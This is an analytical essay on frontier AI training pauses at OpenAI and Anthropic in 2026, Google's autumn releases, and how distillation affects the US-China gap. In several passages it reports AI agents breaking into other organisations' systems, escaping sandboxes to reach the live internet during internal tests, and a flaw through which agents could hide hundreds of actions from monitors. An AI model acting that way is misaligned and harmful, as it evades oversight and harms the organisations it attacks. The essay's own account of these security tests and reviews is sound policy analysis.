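In September OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber features to trusted testers and trained the public version to refuse more requests. OpenAI appears to have matched Anthropic's restraint, since it adopted a similar restriction five months later and for much the same reason.

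OpenAI's division of access to Astra most closely resembles what Anthropic did in June, when it gave the public Fable 5, with the model's most dangerous abilities blocked, and gave approved partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's earlier and more expensive step of keeping the whole model from paying customers for months. It first had the opportunity with GPT-5.5, but released that model generally, while Altman criticised restrictions of this kind.

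OpenAI had also provided for such an arrangement in its 2025 essay on safety, before Mythos existed. The attack on Hugging Face in July had since given OpenAI its own reasons to be cautious.

The essay suggests that OpenAI was following its own policy when it restricted Astra. But that policy said only that OpenAI might restrict a model, and Anthropic had since shown that a developer could do so without losing its business. If Anthropic's example made a difference, it probably made OpenAI more willing to use an option it already had. That would be a weak form of matching, much weaker than Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators, which he made in direct response to Amodei.

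Anthropic has since eased its own access restrictions. On 6 October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of their requests blocked.

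## Paused training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and Google's releases

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos throughout the months when it was unavailable to the public. The holds that OpenAI and Anthropic began in July 2026 went further, because most stopped work on models that were still in training or did not yet exist. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that from July to September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during security tests. That autumn Google released four models in seven weeks, one of which briefly took first place in a widely used ranking.

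### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first paused the kind of work involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause, apparently already over, in which it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Engineers moved safety and alignment research first, so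 capabilities research probably lost more than two weeks.

The new safeguards kept slowing OpenAI down after training resumed. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, it can therefore do about a sixth less of that work while monitoring continues.

The second pause, which covered reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, began on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI repaired its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break through them. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said the agents escaped from their sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October. It disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits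 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. New OpenAI models soon appeared in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which included the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol by 27 October and GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November.

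### What Anthropic stopped

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents reported in late July. The company's share prospectus described a narrower pause, which covered higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model attempts tasks) and certain cybersecurity tests. The prospectus is probably more exact, given the legal risk of a false statement.

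The prospectus, filed on 26 October, also disclosed that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had not planned to start pretraining until November and would now start in January, at least six weeks late. NDTV, however, reported the delay as a pause that had already happened.

Six weeks before 1 January is 20 November, so if the delay is no longer than six weeks, Anthropic had planned to start in the last third of November. In that case, it told investors about the delay more than three weeks before the delay began, and Amodei published his essay at most ten days into the delay.

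Anthropic used the pause to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, and began replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. If the engineers stay in their new teams, the transfers could slow its capabilities work for much longer than six weeks.

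Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

In the same essay, Amodei announced the 14-day research wait and the hold on general release. The hold evidently applies only to models newer than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

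| Hold | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August; largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Customers' use of released models; security tests |
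| GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | The model's release | Work on its successors, once training had resumed |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks, disclosed around the end of August | Higher-risk training environments; certain cybersecurity tests | Lower-risk training |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January 2027 at the earliest | The start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller experiments; sales of existing models |
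| Anthropic's research wait | Announced 30 November; 14 days after each new frontier model | Use of the new model to improve later ones | Alignment, security and safety research |
| Anthropic's release hold | Announced 30 November, with no end date | General release of some newer models | Sales of existing models |

All of these holds are short compared with the slowdown some critics want. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 14-day wait to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, which delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days presumably because the wait recurs with each new AI model, but it is still short because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction,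 but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Even a short wait conflicts somewhat with what Anthropic told investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic would slow down further only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic was imposing a wait on itself alone, though a much shorter one than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

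### Google's autumn

Google had released models irregularly for much of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described what followed as a comeback. Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, came out on 30 September. It scored 50 on the new version of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. A day later Google's next flagship, Carbon, ranked first with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

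Carbon probably stayed there for less than two weeks, because Anthropic released the higher-scoring Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Neon, a cheaper model than Carbon, on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Neon third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

Neon did slightly better than Opus 5.5, which was no longer Anthropic's highest-ranked model. The overall and Vals scores below come from Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*, and the coding figures come from Artificial Analysis.

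| Measure | Gemini 4 Neon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 59 |
| Vals Index, another combined score | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Coding Agent Index | 59 | 58 |
| Average cost of a task in the coding index | $6.86 | $12.61 |

Google's own comparison showed Opus 5.5 ahead on two other coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. None of the differences in ability is large. Carbon and Opus 5.5 both scored a point higher on the Intelligence Index in November than in October, apparently without a new version of either model, so a gap of one or two points means little. Neon and Opus 5.5 differed much more clearly in price, with Neon completing a coding task for little more than half the cost.

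In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had postponed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position is consistent, since a company can think that each developer should hold back its own unsafe models without wanting everyone to stop at once. Because he attributed the delay to concerns about Meta's own model, it is poor evidence that Meta was following OpenAI's example.

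By late October Meta had a new model, Muse Wonder, which scored 50 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis ranked both Muse Wonder and Grok 4.7, from Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), above Carbon on a test of office work. Musk had endorsed Amodei's September essay, but xAI is not publicly known to have paused any training as a result.

### Whether Google exploited the pauses

Google advanced after its two main rivals paused training. Showing that it changed course because of them would require evidence of a decision that Google made after learning of a pause and early enough to affect its models. The table shows how many days Google had to act.

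| Google model | After OpenAI announced its first pause (18 August) | After OpenAI's second pause began (20 September) | After Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay (26 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, 30 September | 43 days | 10 days | Released 26 days earlier |
| Carbon, ranked 28 October | 71 days | 38 days | 2 days |
| Neon, 18 November | 92 days | 59 days | 23 days |

Training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to Anthropic's prospectus as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Safety tests and launch preparations add more time, and Google submitted Carbon to the US government for testing before release. Google had therefore almost certainly begun Argon and Carbon before it heard of any pause. It could have done some of Neon's later training after August. But Neon looks like a planned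 product, because it scored only a point higher than Carbon and filled an obvious place in the series between the expensive flagship and a cheap, fast model called Hydrogen.

Google had little chance to time anything to OpenAI's August pause, because OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it ended. The September pause became public while it was still under way. But OpenAI resumed on 1 October and did not disclose this for three weeks, so a rival deciding on 15 October whether to hurry would have been working from old information.

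Google could have reacted faster by changing its prices or opening access more widely. It limited Carbon to selected users at first, starting with people who defend computer systems, and said it was taking "a deliberate approach to rollout". Its half-price launch offer might look like an attempt to win customers from weakened rivals, but a company in a hurry to do that would have opened the model to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also went on selling the models they had already released, which left little gap for Google to fill.

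OpenAI's restraint may still have helped Google to first place. Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra by only two points in October. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra that month as planned, it might well have scored higher than Carbon. Even if the restraint did help, Google would have overtaken OpenAI without exploiting the pause.

Anthropic also overtook OpenAI by late October with Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. It must have finished training the model before that pause. Anthropic had disclosed its own summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed one, but incidents caused by Anthropic's models are enough to explain its decision without assuming that it was matching OpenAI.

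OpenAI lost some ground but recovered it quickly. In late October its best-ranked model was behind both Google's and Anthropic's. By 18 November, less than seven weeks after OpenAI resumed training, GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of all of Google's models. OpenAI resumed after repairing the flaws it knew about, and there is no sign that Google's progress forced the decision. The episode therefore does not fit the ratchet theory, although the pauses probably took up time that OpenAI could have spent extending its lead.

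It is too early to tell whether rivals exploited Anthropic's delay. The model it postponed would not have come out until 2027, so Anthropic had lost no sales from its absence by early December 2026. If Google responded to the delay by enlarging a training run, the resulting model would not appear before 2027 either.

### Customers and investors

Customers had little to react to in 2026, because the training pauses took no existing product off the market. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered poor by Anthropic's standards. He attributed the slowdown to problems with how long Fable retains customers' data, several unpopular Opus models and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. The pretraining delay cannot have contributed, since the quarter ended in September.

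Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, in early trading on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, citing Reuters. They had begun trading on 19 November after the largest share offering on record, priced at $83. The rise could be read as a sign that investors reward restraint, or at least do not punish it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contrasted it with growing criticism of Anthropic from people concerned about AI safety.

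The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, which it published before selling shares to the public. The essay's newer announcements, such as the release hold and the 14-day wait, could have moved the price, but so could its proposals for laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. Tech Trenches also points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy the shares.

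The share price was also moving a lot without any such news. A rise of 8 per cent to $98.85 implies a previous close of about $91.50. The shares had been below $83 in the week before, so they had already gained at least 10 per cent within days. Over a slightly longer period, the company's value had fallen from a first-day peak of $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News.

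Investors' reaction shows only that they did not panic. A six-week delay may be too short to matter to people who value a company on its profits over many years.

### How outsiders could check a private delay

Tech Trenches complained that only Anthropic knew the original November date. A reader called Archimedes raised a stronger version of this objection in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the following weeks on their later training anyway. In that case, the gap between November and January would be a normal part of the company's cycle, and the announcement would be true but almost meaningless.

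Another reader replied that somebody at Anthropic would expose such a deception. That is a fair answer to suspicions of outright fraud, particularly since Anthropic has described the delay to investors and reassigned more than 100 people. It is a weaker answer to suspicions of exaggeration, because projects of this size often run late. For example, Anthropic's managers might have planned for late November while its engineers privately expected to be ready around Christmas. The company could then truthfully report a six-week delay, even though its caution had caused perhaps two weeks of it, and employees would have no lie to expose.

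Evaluators inside the company could do better. METR had its agreement with Anthropic before the planned start of pretraining, and its staff could look for three kinds of evidence:

- planning documents and reservations of computing capacity from before the decision, which would show whether the November date was realistic;
- records of what the chips did from November to January, which would show whether Anthropic left them idle, moved them to security work or used them to improve models it already had;
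- the standard of security and alignment that Anthropic set itself, and whether it had met that standard when pretraining began.

The 14-day wait would be harder to check. Computer logs could show whether anyone had used the new model for research too early, but not always whether that research was an exempt safety project. For instance, better tools for finding errors in a training run help make a model both safer and more capable. METR could report doubtful cases, but Anthropic decides which projects are exempt.

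METR has not said publicly that it will examine any of this. Such access helped METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, find several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

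## Whether followers slow down when the leader does

A follower that advances partly by learning from the leader may slow down when the leader does. Google has its own chips, data and research, so it could keep going while OpenAI and Anthropic paused. But Chinese developers have far fewer chips and learn a great deal from the American models they are trying to catch. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a rival's capability does not depend on the leader's, so the rival gains every month the leader gives up.

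### Drafting

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, described the way Chinese AI companies follow American ones as drafting. In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort.

The best-known form of imitation is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. American frontier developers have no better model to imitate, so they rely on expensive reinforcement learning, and followers can then collect the solutions the leaders' models find. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. It also reports that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's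 models in five months, by Anthropic's count.

Followers also copy methods that the leader has shown to work, as outsiders did with GPT-2. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Seeing that a product is possible can also change what a company works on. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* thought DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT had not come out.

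Imitation also gets cheaper with time. Leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest training data and reinforcement learning environments, which suppliers often sell to others for much less a few months later. Chips and software improve in the meantime. Methods spread as researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and spies may steal a method or the model weights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, doubts that these advantages can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Leaders copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their weights. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation favours followers the most, but Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the computing power they need only several-fold. It also works less well on small models. DeepSeek's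 R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its output scored 72.6 per cent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9 per cent.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports two forecasts of when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, predicted a match by the end of 2026, and an American think tank predicted one in February 2027. Those dates are about nine and ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

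The measurements below cover different abilities. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures general capability, while the UK's AISI tested only cybersecurity, using short tasks and simulated attacks, as Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* explains. The AISI figures come from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The figures for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, come from CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

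| Source of the measurement | Models compared | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Leading Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
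| American and British governments | Kimi K3 and American models | Cybersecurity | About 6 months |

Measuring the gap in cybersecurity may make followers look closer to the leader than they are in general. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have benefited from following the leader most in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs programs by itself, and hacking uses much the same skills.

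Sources also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that it was, and SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calculates that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a growing gap when it rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model eight months older. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that the gap on Artificial Analysis' index was roughly constant. By late November 2026, however, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* warned that the gap could grow to nine months.

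All the measured gaps are between models that outsiders can test. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said the real gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to account for unreleased models, which would make the true gap closer to nine months than seven.

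### What drafting is worth to China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. The estimate combines Epoch AI's measurements with work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank:

1. Epoch AI's average puts Chinese models seven months behind.
2. IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Past progress suggests that this should produce a lead of about 13 months.
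3. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.
4. Adding the 6.5 months to the measured gap gives 13.5 months, close to the 13 that the difference in computing power predicts.

The last step is reassuring, but the evidence for the third is thin, because distillation's effect on a few tests of one model family may not carry over to a whole industry. Other estimates are broadly similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of drafting.

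80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This fits IFP's other figures. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth about 3.25 months and a fourfold advantage is worth 6.5. On the same scale, a tenfold advantage would be worth about 11 months, slightly less than the one to two years suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

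ChinaTalk considered two ways the United States might slow down: limiting computing power or limiting the use of AI to do AI research. It concluded that either would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. That conclusion depends on how strict the limits are. By IFP's figures, giving up half their computing power would shorten the companies' lead by about three months, while giving up three quarters would shorten it by 6.5 months, almost the whole measured lead. This simple calculation omits the fact that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy, which would help preserve the lead.

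American companies could instead keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

### An example with six-month delays

Suppose a leader releases each model as soon as it is ready, and a follower takes six months to turn what it learns from a release into an equally good model, so the leader is six months ahead. The leader then starts waiting six months before releasing each new model, while still using the models internally and working as fast as before.

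For the first six months, the follower progresses at its usual speed because it is still learning from earlier releases. It has then used them up, and for the next six months a follower that depends wholly on releases makes no progress, while one that depends on them for half its progress moves at half speed. After a year, the resumed releases begin to help, and both followers return to full speed.

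| Follower's dependence on releases | True gap after a year | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | 9 months | 3 months |
| None | 6 months | None |

The true gap is between each developer's best models, released or not. It widens in the first two cases, although customers comparing released models would see either no change or a follower catching up. The true gap stays the same only if the follower learns nothing from releases.

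The gap can also shrink if the delay slows the leader's own work, for example by reducing its revenue. Let d be the share of the follower's progress that depends on releases, h the length of the hold in months, and x the months of its own progress that the leader loses. Once the effects have worked through, the true gap changes by

dh − (1 − d)x months.

With a half-dependent follower and a six-month hold, the gap stays at six months if the leader loses six months of progress, and closes if it loses more.

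If the leader halts development, h = 0. A six-month halt would eventually shorten its lead over the half-dependent follower by three months and leave its lead over the wholly dependent one unchanged. But both followers would first catch up with the leader, because they could still learn from the models already released. If the halt continued, the half-dependent follower would pass the leader, and the wholly dependent one would have nothing left to copy.

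By ChinaTalk's figures, drafting on American models cuts a 13-month lead by about half. That doesn't mean drafting accounts for half of each month's progress, so the figures don't show which follower China resembles more. They do suggest that delayed releases could not widen the gap beyond 13 or 14 months, because Chinese developers could stay that close without American models.

### The crackdown on distillation

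Anthropic and OpenAI provided a partial test in autumn 2026 by making their models harder to copy without slowing their own work. They hid the models' full reasoning and used classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data.

Zhipu then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attributed the delay partly to effective safeguards against distillation. American restrictions on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay that month, although the source thought the restrictions could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all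 its overseas computing power.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the researcher Kyle Chan said that limits on distillation would mostly affect the later training of intermediate models, while limits on chips would mostly affect the pretraining of flagships. GLM-5.5 is a flagship, so it does not fit his distinction neatly. One anonymous account of one model is also weak evidence about a whole industry. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3.

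The safeguards against distillation may not last either. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude, and notes that a coding agent's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

### Followers that need the leader less

A long American slowdown might encourage Chinese companies to become independent, which would reduce d. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has already begun to do so. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that it would not distil other companies' models, because copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly let it get ahead. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, but the company has other income, so it can wait.

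*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts, and that China has plenty of experts to hire. In his view, distilled data only gives a model a start, and the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* adds that large Chinese technology companies have their own data, so they need distillation much less than independent start-ups do. A slowdown by the leader might therefore hold back Moonshot and Zhipu but hardly affect ByteDance. Developing models without distillation would still take time and chips, and ByteDance's experience suggests that developers who try it fall further behind at first.

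Customers may also leave, because in the half-dependent case the gap between released models shrinks to three months, and Chinese models are usually cheaper and free to download. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide use of open models helps developers improve them, which attracts more users. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Epoch AI cautions that most Claude users probably do not go through OpenRouter.

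ChinaTalk expects delays to hurt American companies but doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the lost revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and free downloads bring in little money. Losing customers would therefore hurt the leader more than it would help its followers, but it would still raise x if it left the leader with less to spend on research.

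A leader's restraint does much less to slow rivals at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic learn from one another's methods, but none can get far by imitating a model no better than its own. If Anthropic alone holds back, Google has little reason to slow down, and Chinese developers can distil from Google or OpenAI instead. For instance, GPT-5.5 was on general sale while Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil freely from that developer's model. ChinaTalk's findings therefore support rules for all American companies much more strongly than restraint by one.

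### A pause as an opening for talks

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should act before it has an agreement with China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

In September Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises him for not saying which abilities make up that lead. The limit is also slightly too strict if followers' progress depends partly on the leader's. In the example above, a leader that worked at half speed for a year would lose six months of progress, but the half-dependent follower would stay at least about six weeks behind. A complete six-month halt would use up the whole lead, at least for a while.

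Either way, the lead would be far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary, even if the lead doubled once drafting ended. In the worked example that gave Gan the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project supposes that American regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

The voluntary restraint that companies have tried delays AI development much less. The group's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the law required the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later.

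Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Drafting could make the pause less risky, but a slowdown caused by drafting would not show whether China would agree to a deal. A Chinese company that slows down because it has less to copy has not chosen restraint, and may speed up again as soon as it finds another way to advance.
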